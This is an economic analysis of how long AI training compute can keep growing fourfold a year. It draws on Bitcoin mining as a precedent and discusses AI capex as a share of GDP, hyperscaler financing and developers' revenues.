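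Other researchers have looked for the link without assuming a model of miners' behavior, usually with a Granger test, which checks whether past changes in one series improve forecasts of another. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) reports that these studies have repeatedly found that price leads hashrate by one to six weeks, and not the reverse. Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, used daily data from 2010 to 2026 and found that price led hashrate and other measures of network activity by 13 to 61 days. They tested changes rather than levels so that the long rise of both series couldn't make them look related when they weren't.

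Miners can react much faster when they don't have to buy new machines. *Pricing Security in Proof-of-Work Systems* (2020) examined pairs of related currencies that the same machines can mine, such as Bitcoin and its offshoot Bitcoin Cash. In hourly data, miners moved toward whichever coin had gained in price, and price changes rarely followed miners' moves.

A Granger test shows only which series moves first. But the timing fits the economics, since switching existing machines takes hours and installing new ones takes weeks. No similarly direct mechanism would make the price follow hashrate.

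### Interruptions

In November and December 2018, bitcoin's price fell by about half. Miners shut down enough machines to lower the mining difficulty 31 percent from its October peak.

The fall in 2021 was larger but had a different cause. Chinese authorities ordered miners to close that spring, when China probably had close to half of the world's hashrate. Difficulty fell 45 percent between May and July. The revenue that paid for mining machines remained, and with fewer miners sharing the same coins, those outside China earned more per machine. Chinese owners shipped their machines abroad, and by January 2022 hashrate was back at its old level.

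Bitcoin lost 64 percent of its value during 2022, yet difficulty rose by about 45 percent because miners were still receiving machines they had ordered at the high prices of 2021. A drop in revenue can therefore take more than a year to show up in hashrate.

Halvings interrupt mining's growth on a schedule known in advance. The reward started at 50 coins a block and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about four years. It fell to 25 coins in November 2012, to 12.5 in July 2016, to 6.25 in May 2020 and to 3.125 in April 2024. Each halving immediately cuts revenue almost in half, so the price has to double every four years to keep revenue level. After the 2024 halving, difficulty fell only about 10 percent by July, because miners had known the date and most machines were profitable enough to keep running on half the income.

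The latest decline began after the price passed $126,000 in October 2025. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that difficulty peaked that November and then fell 19.9 percent, the third-deepest decline since ASICs took over mining. Hashrate dropped from more than 1,000 EH/s to about 868 EH/s in late July 2026. It recovered to nearly 1,100 EH/s by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026).

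Then the price fell again. In early December, US security agencies urged upgrades to encryption, and The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) describes growing concern that AI could break the cryptography protecting digital currencies. The table shows the hashprice, which is what miners earned for each PH/s. The November figures come from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) and from Belov, who also gives the December figure.

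| Date in 2026 | Daily revenue per PH/s |
|---|---|
| Week to November 2 | $33.10 |
| November 29 | $25.93 |
| December 6 | $19.04 |

The November 29 figure was a record low at the time. At the December rate and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, an S19K Pro earns about a dollar a day less than its electricity costs, while an S21 XP earns 77 cents a day more.

Total revenue is now about 65 percent lower than at the record price, but hashrate at the end of November was only about 7 percent below its level of a year earlier. This is partly because miners have had only days to respond to the latest fall. Revenue at the peak was also around $50 a day per PH/s, three times what it costs to power that much hashrate with an S21 XP, so owners could lose most of their revenue before they had a reason to switch off their machines.

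### From mining to AI

Some miners have found a better use for their electricity in AI data centers. ChinaTechNews.com reports multibillion-dollar data center agreements by Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf, with Hut 8's contracts alone totaling $26.6 billion. In early 2026 a group of mining stocks gained 56 percent while bitcoin fell 17 percent. Publicly traded miners sold over 32,000 bitcoins in the first quarter, more than in all of 2025.

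To run AI models, these companies can reuse their sites and grid connections, but not their mining chips. A new data center might wait years for a grid connection. One megawatt runs about 74 PH/s of S21 XP machines. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, those machines earned their owner roughly $900,000 a year after electricity at the October 2025 price, and earn about $77,000 now.

If a miner could rent its site to an AI tenant, the cost of mining includes the rent it gives up. If that rent would earn the miner $500,000 a year per megawatt after all costs, running an S21 XP costs another 1.85 cents a day per TH/s. The machine's break-even hashrate then falls from 1,250 to 580 EH/s, even if the coin price and the machines stay the same.

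That applies only to sites that AI companies want. When some miners leave, the rest earn more per machine, so those with cheap power in places unsuitable for AI have a reason to expand. This may be why hashrate recovered between July and October while well-known companies were leaving the business.

### Growth on flat revenue

*Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (2020) models mining at a constant coin price. In the model, miners keep buying machines, but only enough to offset the declining value of the old ones, and hashrate grows at the rate of technological progress. The supercomputers on the TOP500 list followed a similar pattern.

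Halvings make it worse for bitcoin. If guesses per joule grow 14 percent a year, they rise 69 percent in four years, while the reward falls by half. At a constant coin price and with fees as low as they are now, the hashrate miners can afford would shrink by about 16 percent between one halving and the next. Guesses per joule would have to grow about 20 percent a year to keep it level. *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020) raised the possibility of such a "peak hash". Its model assumes that miners care only about immediate profit, though many have mined at a loss in the hope that the price would rise.

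At December's price, the industry earns about $7 billion a year, less than a hundredth of one percent of world output. Miners' spending was limited by their own revenue, which sometimes fell by half within weeks, so a spending ceiling based on the size of the economy would not have predicted the industry's slowdowns.

AI developers could slow their purchases just as quickly if they lost revenue or investors' confidence. But bitcoin is an extreme case, because its software fixes the number of coins, so doubling the mining hardware produces no more of them. An AI developer that doubles its computing may have more to sell.

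## How much room AI spending has left

Companies now invest about $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centers, roughly 140 times what the Bitcoin industry earns. This investment is close to 1 percent of world output, so it can double only a few more times, even if its ceiling is very high. A single training run has more room to grow than total investment does, because it uses only a small part of the capacity already paid for.

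### Three shares that can rise

The compute in one training run equals

run's share of its developer's compute × developer's share of world AI compute × world AI compute

World AI compute depends in turn on price-performance and on companies' capital expenditure (capex) on chips and data centers. Training compute can grow faster than the economy if these three shares rise: the training run's share of its developer's compute, the developer's share of world AI compute, and AI capex as a share of economic output.

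Growing fourfold each year takes two doublings. Better price-performance and economic growth supply about 0.6 of a doubling a year, so the other 1.4 must come from increases in the three shares combined. Doubling any one share sustains fourfold growth for about eight and a half months.

The final training run's share of compute is the hardest to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users). Research took a larger share in 2024, but even then most research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

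OpenAI ended 2025 with computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, OpenAI's chips could have done the arithmetic for Grok 4, the largest known training run, in about eight days. Half of them could have done about 16 times as much arithmetic as Grok 4 required in nine months, the longest a training run makes economic sense.

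A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, or two years of growth at fourfold a year, but a developer could probably use only about one or two of those doublings. If it gave half its chips to one run and the other half to its users, it would have none left for experiments, and inference is taking a growing share of the total. OpenAI's undisclosed runs may also already be larger than Grok 4, which would leave less room for growth.

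### Who uses the world's AI compute

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The world total is uncertain because it depends on how long buyers take to install chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

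The table combines these two totals with the estimates that Epoch AI published in September.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
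| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

With the slower installation, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 24 percent, somewhat above You's range. The compute outside these five companies probably runs smaller developers' models, openly available models, and systems for other purposes, such as recommending videos.

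A developer can raise its share of compute by renting data centers that already exist. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was about 2 percent of the compute running at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute bills are growing much faster than the industry's investment. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts Anthropic's spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If Anthropic's bill keeps growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, together they will pay about $1.1 trillion a year by the second half of 2028, more than the whole industry now invests. Some of that growth comes from higher rents, so their share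 of the world's compute is rising more slowly than one would expect from their bills.

In You's example, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent in five.

The total may not keep tripling, though. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by You, finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If new capacity keeps growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow toward 2.5× a year. The two companies' share would then double about every year and a half and reach 80 percent in three years.

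Even with chips improving 1.49× a year, tripling total compute every year would require capex to double annually. If capex started at 1 percent of world output, it would reach about 5 percent when the two companies' share of compute reached 40 percent, and more than 25 percent when their share reached 80 percent. Capex would therefore probably have to stop doubling before the two companies had taken over everyone else's compute.

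### The size of the buildout

Totals for AI capex depend on which companies they include. Van Nieuwerburgh counts five hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle), whose capex rose from $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. The market research firm TrendForce also counts four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). It puts capex for all nine at $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent, and forecasts more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

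Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds SpaceX to the five hyperscalers instead. These six companies were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, three times the rate at the start of 2025.

All three totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out smaller cloud companies. They also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which have mostly rented their computing. Klein expects both to become large direct buyers as they develop their own data centers.

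TrendForce forecasts growth of 60 percent in 2027, up from its earlier forecast of 50 percent. Forecasts for later years are much lower. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 through 2030, according to data company S&P Global Market Intelligence, as reported in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. If they spend a little over $800 billion in 2026, that total implies growth of less than 20 percent a year afterward.

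Capex growing that slowly could not support fourfold growth in training compute for long, but these forecasts have tended to be too low. The $5.8 trillion forecast was $5.3 trillion in August. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's estimate of AI capex for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

### Why the shares of GDP differ

Published estimates of AI investment range from 1 to 5 percent of US GDP, mainly because they count different things. The table includes two estimates from *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

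| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, narrow | Data centers with their equipment, and factories for chips and other electronics | Mid-2025 | 1% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, broad | The same, plus all other IT equipment and software | Mid-2025 | 5% |
| Klein | Computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
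| Klein, above the 2009–2024 average | The same, minus the usual 1.3% | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.2% |
| Epoch AI | AI capex worldwide, divided by US GDP | 2026 | 3% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September version | A scenario for US data centers, their equipment and power supply | Average for 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

Businesses bought computers and software long before the AI boom, so the broad measure of 5 percent includes a lot of ordinary spending. For computers, Epoch AI estimates the ordinary spending by extending the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP, and attributes everything above that trend to AI. The resulting figure for AI is too low if companies are cutting their ordinary computer purchases to pay for AI, and too high if those purchases are growing.

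Epoch AI's 3 percent is also worldwide spending divided by one country's output, whereas Klein counts only investment in the United States. Imported chips count fully as US investment but add nothing to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. Investment is therefore a poor guide to AI's contribution to economic growth, but a spending ceiling is a limit on what buyers pay, wherever the chips come from.

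Van Nieuwerburgh's figure comes from a scenario for the future. He estimates that a one-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion, close to Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a typical one. In the scenario, companies complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which costs about $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. Work on projects finished later brings the total to $10.3 trillion.

The percentage was 2.8 in the March version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, 3.63 in the September version and 3.2 in the October version. Greenstein (2026) argues in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* that none of these figures should be treated as a forecast, because a forecast would have to allow for bottlenecks, prices and politics. Greenstein considers 3 percent unlikely and half the October figure, or 1.6 percent, plausible.

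The dispute hardly matters for fourfold growth in training compute. If spending grew 2.7× a year, it would rise from Klein's 2.5 percent of GDP to 3.63 percent in less than five months. Even a buildout that averaged 3.63 percent of GDP for eight years would fall far short of what fourfold growth requires once developers' shares of the world's compute stop rising.

### Years left at fourfold growth

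The next table applies the time-left formula to three starting points. Two come from worldwide AI capex of $1 trillion a year, which is about 3 percent of US output and 1 percent of world output. The third, 1.2 percent, is Klein's measure of unusual spending inside the United States. In the table, output grows 2 percent a year and capex grows 2.7× a year, the rate that fourfold compute growth requires when the other two shares stay constant.

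| Ceiling | Years left: US output, starting from 3% | Years left: US output, starting from 1.2% | Years left: world output, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Added if OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20% to 80% of world AI compute | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Added if the run's share of its developer's compute doubles | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

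A ceiling of 5 percent of GDP has precedents in individual countries. Spending on American railroads peaked at 5 to 6 percent. Aldasoro and colleagues find that Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s were each more than five times as large, as a share of GDP, as AI investment was in 2025. Ten percent is slightly more than the share the United States spent on its military during the Vietnam War. At 20 percent, AI spending would equal most of total US investment today.

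If the ceiling is 5 percent of output and both additions in the table's last two rows are included, fourfold growth could continue for about 2.7 years measured against US output or 3.8 years against world output, ending between mid-2029 and late 2030. If price-performance improves only 1.3× a year, every duration in the table is about an eighth shorter.

The shares can rise in any order. Capex is currently growing more slowly than 2.7× a year, and the leading developers are making up the difference by taking a larger share of world compute. This doesn't add to the total room for growth, because each doubling of their share now leaves one fewer for later.

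World output is in one respect the better denominator for AI spending, because AI companies sell to customers and borrow from investors in many countries. But a few American companies do most of the spending, and how much they can spend depends on their own income and credit.

### Spending more than the business brings in

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for their data centers from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Epoch AI fitted trends to their accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. If those trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

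The date when capex exceeds operating cash flow differs a lot by company. Oracle had already reached that point by June 2026, and Amazon was about to. On the same trends, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web reports that Amazon's cash left after capex fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, although its operating cash flow rose 30 percent.

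A company's profits can rise even while it spends more cash than it brings in, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life. All five hyperscalers remain profitable, but they have to cover the shortfall with money from investors or their own savings.

That gap grows quickly. Suppose capex and operating cash flow are both $900 billion a year when they cross. If Epoch AI's trends continued, the companies would have to find about $420 billion elsewhere a year later and $1.2 trillion the year after. If capex grew 2.7× a year instead, the gap would be $1.3 trillion after one year. For comparison, the five companies' entire capex in 2025 was more than $400 billion.

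Companies have begun to raise money from investors. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, had more than $200 billion in loans to AI-related companies by early 2026, almost 8 percent of all their lending. Aldasoro and colleagues expect these loans to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. They also point out that the loans carry about the same interest as loans to other companies, while AI companies' share prices reflect expectations of extraordinary profits, so either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

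The hyperscalers still have little debt for companies of their size. According to 金融界, analysts expect the five to have $311 billion of debt net of cash in fiscal 2027, less than half of one year's operating cash flow. The companies could borrow several times as much before lenders would have reason to worry about repayment. But $311 billion would cover only the slow growth that analysts expect, not a gap of more than $1 trillion a year.

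### Whose promises support the debt

Much of the borrowing depends on spending promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose money. The two companies account for about $1 trillion, or 40 percent, of the $2.5 trillion in future revenue that Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have under contract.

Anthropic has committed to pay more than $895 billion, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. But its customers mostly pay for what they use, often without long-term contracts, and Anthropic's commitments stay the same even if demand falls short.

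Anthropic also lost $23.3 billion in that quarter. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but You's figure for compute and infrastructure is nearly $10 billion, well below the quarter's revenue. If the loss and compute figures are both right, most of the loss came from something else.

The commitments are large, but far smaller than the current trend would require. Anthropic now spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. That spending would need to grow only about 50 percent a year to total $448 billion by the end of 2030. If it grew fourfold a year, the total would be about $10 trillion. Anthropic can still sign more contracts, so the gap doesn't predict a slowdown, but nobody has yet promised to pay for most of the growth that the trend would require.

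Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cites the nearly $50 billion that investors lent for Anthropic's data centers and chips, under a plan Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of that pays for Google-designed chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom, the chips' supplier, covers much of any remaining loss.

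Broadcom's promise covers $30 billion of the debt. Investors demanded 8.5 percent interest on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such protection, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected part. Some of that gap exists because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Google gives similar support to the remaining $15 billion, which pays for five data centers.

The case shows that investors will lend very large sums for AI, but they lent only 9 percent of this money without a supplier's support. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. The first deal covers a little over one gigawatt, so on the same terms Broadcom might have to guarantee as much as $600 billion. Suppliers' credit can support at most a few more doublings of the buildout, unless lenders come to trust the AI developers themselves.

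### Investors' confidence and local opposition

Aldasoro and colleagues warn that heavier borrowing makes the wider financial system more vulnerable if AI investments disappoint. Trouble could spread through private lending, which outsiders can't easily observe, and through circular financing among AI companies. In Anthropic's case, for example, suppliers guarantee the debt that pays for their own products.

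Aldasoro and colleagues also think that share and bond prices could fall sharply if AI companies don't earn as much as investors expect. Lower share prices would make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, as Alphabet did, and lenders would probably become more cautious at the same time.

Analysts were still raising their forecasts of hyperscalers' spending in late 2026. After the companies' autumn results, analysts added $189 billion to their capex forecasts for fiscal 2026 to 2028 but only $102 billion to their forecasts of operating cash flow, according to 金融界. The companies will therefore depend even more on investors' confidence than analysts had expected.

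Local opposition can stop a project that already has financing. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that the governor-elect of Texas wanted a pause on new data center construction.

Developers can avoid a ban in one town by building in another, but a pause across a state as large as Texas would be harder to avoid. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario already assumes that developers never complete 43 percent of the capacity it covers (227 of 527 gigawatts).

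## Whether AI can raise its own spending ceiling

If AI capex grew 2.7× a year, as fourfold annual compute growth requires, it would rise from 1 to 10 percent of world output in about two and a half years. That estimate assumes a fixed ceiling and an economy growing 2 percent a year, and AI might change both. If investors expect customers to pay for AI, they might spend a larger share of output on it than earlier investors spent on railroads. AI might also make the economy grow faster, so that the same share would amount to more dollars. Bitcoin miners can't raise their spending ceiling this way, because buying more machines doesn't increase their combined revenue.

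### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. That is growth of 47 percent, down from 144 percent the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

More recent figures are run rates, which project current sales over a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* puts the run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $65 billion at the end of July 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts it at $81 billion at the end of October. The run rate grew sevenfold in the first seven months and 25 percent in the next three, which is equivalent to 2.4× a year. In the filing for its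 stock market listing, Anthropic warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports a run rate of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than the company had hoped for. Insiders blame the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, while OpenAI points to growth in advertising and new opportunities in cybersecurity.

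Anthropic is close to covering its costs. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, it had an adjusted profit of 15 percent of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments rather than a computing expense. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, more than its revenue.

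Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months. Revenue at the October run rate would cover that but leave only $11 billion for everything else. The $70 billion is about 1.8 times Anthropic's current annual compute spending, an increase that again falls short of the recent fourfold growth.

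### How much revenue the hardware needs

Owners of AI hardware have to earn back its price, plus a return, before it wears out or becomes obsolete. The revenue they need is

revenue per year = cost of hardware × yearly charge ÷ margin

The margin here is the share of revenue left after all costs except hardware. The yearly charge is the fraction of the price that owners must recover each year. For a required return *r* and a life of *L* years, it is

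yearly charge = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*L*))

With a 15 percent return and a four-year life, the annual charge is 35 percent of the hardware's cost. Hardware that cost $1 trillion has to bring in $350 billion a year after other costs, which takes $700 billion of revenue at a 50 percent margin before compute costs. Anthropic's margin on that basis was roughly 55 percent in the third quarter, or 73 percent excluding stock-based pay and donations.

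The table uses a 15 percent return throughout. The last two columns include older hardware that is still in use.

| Life of hardware | Revenue needed from $1 trillion of hardware, 50% margin | The same, 70% margin | All hardware in use, if capex grew 2.7× a year to reach $1 trillion, 50% margin | All hardware in use, if capex stays at $1 trillion, 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $0.9 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
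| 4 years | $0.7 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 6 years | $0.5 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

A buildout is easiest to pay for while spending is growing quickly, because the stock of installed hardware is still small relative to current spending. If hardware lasts four years, the annual revenue needed is about equal to capex while capex grows 2.7× a year, but rises to 2.8 times capex once spending has been level for a few years. Holding capex at 5 percent of world output would therefore require AI revenue of about 14 percent of output, and holding it at 10 percent would require about 28 percent.

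We can estimate the revenue that the hyperscalers' actual purchases require. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the five companies' capex at about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, before the boom. It rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and they use a forecast of $755 billion for 2026. If everything above $150 billion a year is for AI, that comes to $912 billion over three years. With a four-year life, it would have to support revenue of about $640 billion in 2027 at a 50 percent margin, or $460 billion at 70 percent. (Buildings last longer than chips, which might lower these figures by a sixth.)

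The run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI total $131 billion. Other companies also earn money from AI, for example by using it to sell advertising, so the shortfall is smaller than this comparison suggests. But Anthropic's payments to cloud companies don't reduce the shortfall, because that money comes from Anthropic's customers and investors. Ehsan points out that Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic and get some of the money back as cloud spending.

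Rental prices look more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) studies a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building. Cloud companies quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. The paper concludes that a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year, though these figures imply only five to nine months. To earn 15 percent over four years, the owner needs $1.8 million a year in rent, so the lower quoted rent could fall 73 percent before the owner missed that return.

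Those rental prices can't apply to the whole buildout. $1 trillion buys about 220,000 racks at $4.5 million each. Renting them all at those prices would cost tenants at least $1.5 trillion a year, eleven times what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn. Quoted rents are a poor guide to the revenue from an average chip because large customers negotiate lower prices and many data centers serve their owners' products.

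AI revenue could outgrow the economy for some time by replacing other spending, such as wages or advertising in other media. But if it reached 14 or 28 percent of world output, AI would be doing a large part of the world's work, which would probably also make output grow faster.

### What faster economic growth would buy

If spending stays a constant share of output, it grows only as fast as output. With price-performance improving 1.49× a year, output would have to grow about 2.7× a year, or 170 percent, for compute to grow fourfold a year. The table applies the time-left formula to slower output growth, assuming spending starts at 1 percent of world output and grows 2.7× a year. The last column gives compute growth if spending instead stays a constant share of output.

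| Output growth per year | Years until spending reaches 5% of output | Years until it reaches 10% | Compute growth per year at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.5× |
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.6× |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.6× |
| 30% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9× |
| 100% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 3.0× |
| 170% | no limit | no limit | 4.0× |

Economic growth of 10 percent a year would be extraordinary, but it would delay spending from reaching the ceiling of 5 percent of output by less than two months. Growth of 30 percent, which doubles output every 2.6 years, would delay it by less than seven months. The faster growth would also have to start almost immediately, because spending would otherwise reach 5 percent by mid-2028.

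Expected growth could have a larger effect by persuading investors to accept a higher ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 5 to 10 percent adds more time (over eight months) than 30 percent growth would.

Building data centers has already raised US growth, but much of the equipment is imported, which reduces the effect. Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to annualized GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imported equipment. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Imports matter less for a ceiling based on world output, because they count as output in the countries that make them. The boost depends on companies continuing to build, so a lasting rise in output has to come from the use of AI.

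### What the investment implies

Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI must have become for the hyperscalers' spending to make sense. They assume that the last dollar invested earns exactly the required 15 percent return, and that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year. In their model, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so if companies want three times as much capital, they must believe productivity has tripled.

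In 2022, according to the model, the companies' $155 billion of capex only replaced worn-out equipment, so they had $620 billion of capital. Suppose they now want *m* times as much and build it all in the first year. They have to buy the new capital, replace the quarter of the old capital that wears out, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Wachter and Wachter expect capex to total $2,452 billion from 2024 through 2027, so

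620 × (*m* − 0.75) + 3 × 620 × 0.25 × *m* = 2,452

and *m* is 2.7. Nearly half of the total is their own estimate for 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance. Stopping the sum at 2026 would lower *m* to 2.0.

They then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent probability. They chose 50 percent to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and had no evidence that it is the right figure.

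| Further jumps | Probability | GDP added by AI | AI's share of output | AI investment per year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

These results are far above most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, but they wouldn't sustain fourfold compute growth for long. Without another jump, annual investment falls 60 percent from the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027. With one jump, it ends up slightly higher than in 2027, and with two, it roughly triples. Investment would temporarily exceed these levels while companies built up their capital. Spending that grows 2.7× a year triples in 13 months.

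Faster growth doesn't help much either. Adding 58 percent to GDP over seven years is 6.8 percent a year on top of ordinary growth. Spending would then reach a 5 percent ceiling about six weeks later, or somewhat more if most of the growth came at once.

Investment reflects only what companies expect. Telecom companies' capital spending rose 2.6-fold between 1995 and 2000, and the same method would have implied a large rise in productivity just before the crash. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI spending may be a bubble, and write that the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the expected boom fails to arrive. They also warn that companies may overinvest because each hopes to win the same customers. The implied jump in productivity, calculated separately for each company, ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

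### A model without a fixed ceiling

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, models investment and automation together rather than inferring anything from current capex. Spending on chips and research increases the available compute, and more compute lets AI do a larger fraction of the economy's tasks, which raises output. Investors then choose how much of that output to reinvest in AI and how much to leave for consumption. The share they invest can rise along with output, so the model doesn't assume a fixed ceiling on spending.

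GATE's results depend heavily on the assumption that, with enough compute, AI could do every task. With the model's standard settings, it pays to invest far more than companies actually do, and economic growth rises well above its historical rate before automation is complete. The basic version also assumes that investors know in advance how much compute automation will take, which anyone lending money for a real data center has to guess.

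A simpler calculation shows how fast automation would have to proceed. Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, AI does its tasks at no cost, and displaced workers move to the remaining ones. When people do only half the tasks, twice as many of them work on each, and output doubles. For output to grow 2.7× a year, people's share of the tasks would have to fall to 37 percent after one year and 14 percent after two. For growth of 30 percent a year, it would have to fall to 77 percent after one year. Less automation would be enough if automated tasks could partly replace the others, but delays in retraining workers or building equipment would slow growth.

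### Whether productivity gains could pay the bill

*The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024), a working paper from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, assumes that training costs keep growing about 2.5× a year and that at least five companies build their own hardware. AI investment then reaches $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035. The 2035 figure is 160 percent of projected world output, so the trend has to break before then. Martens describes the 2030 figure as 7 percent of world GDP, but by the paper's own numbers it is 7 percent of world investment and only 1.7 percent of GDP.

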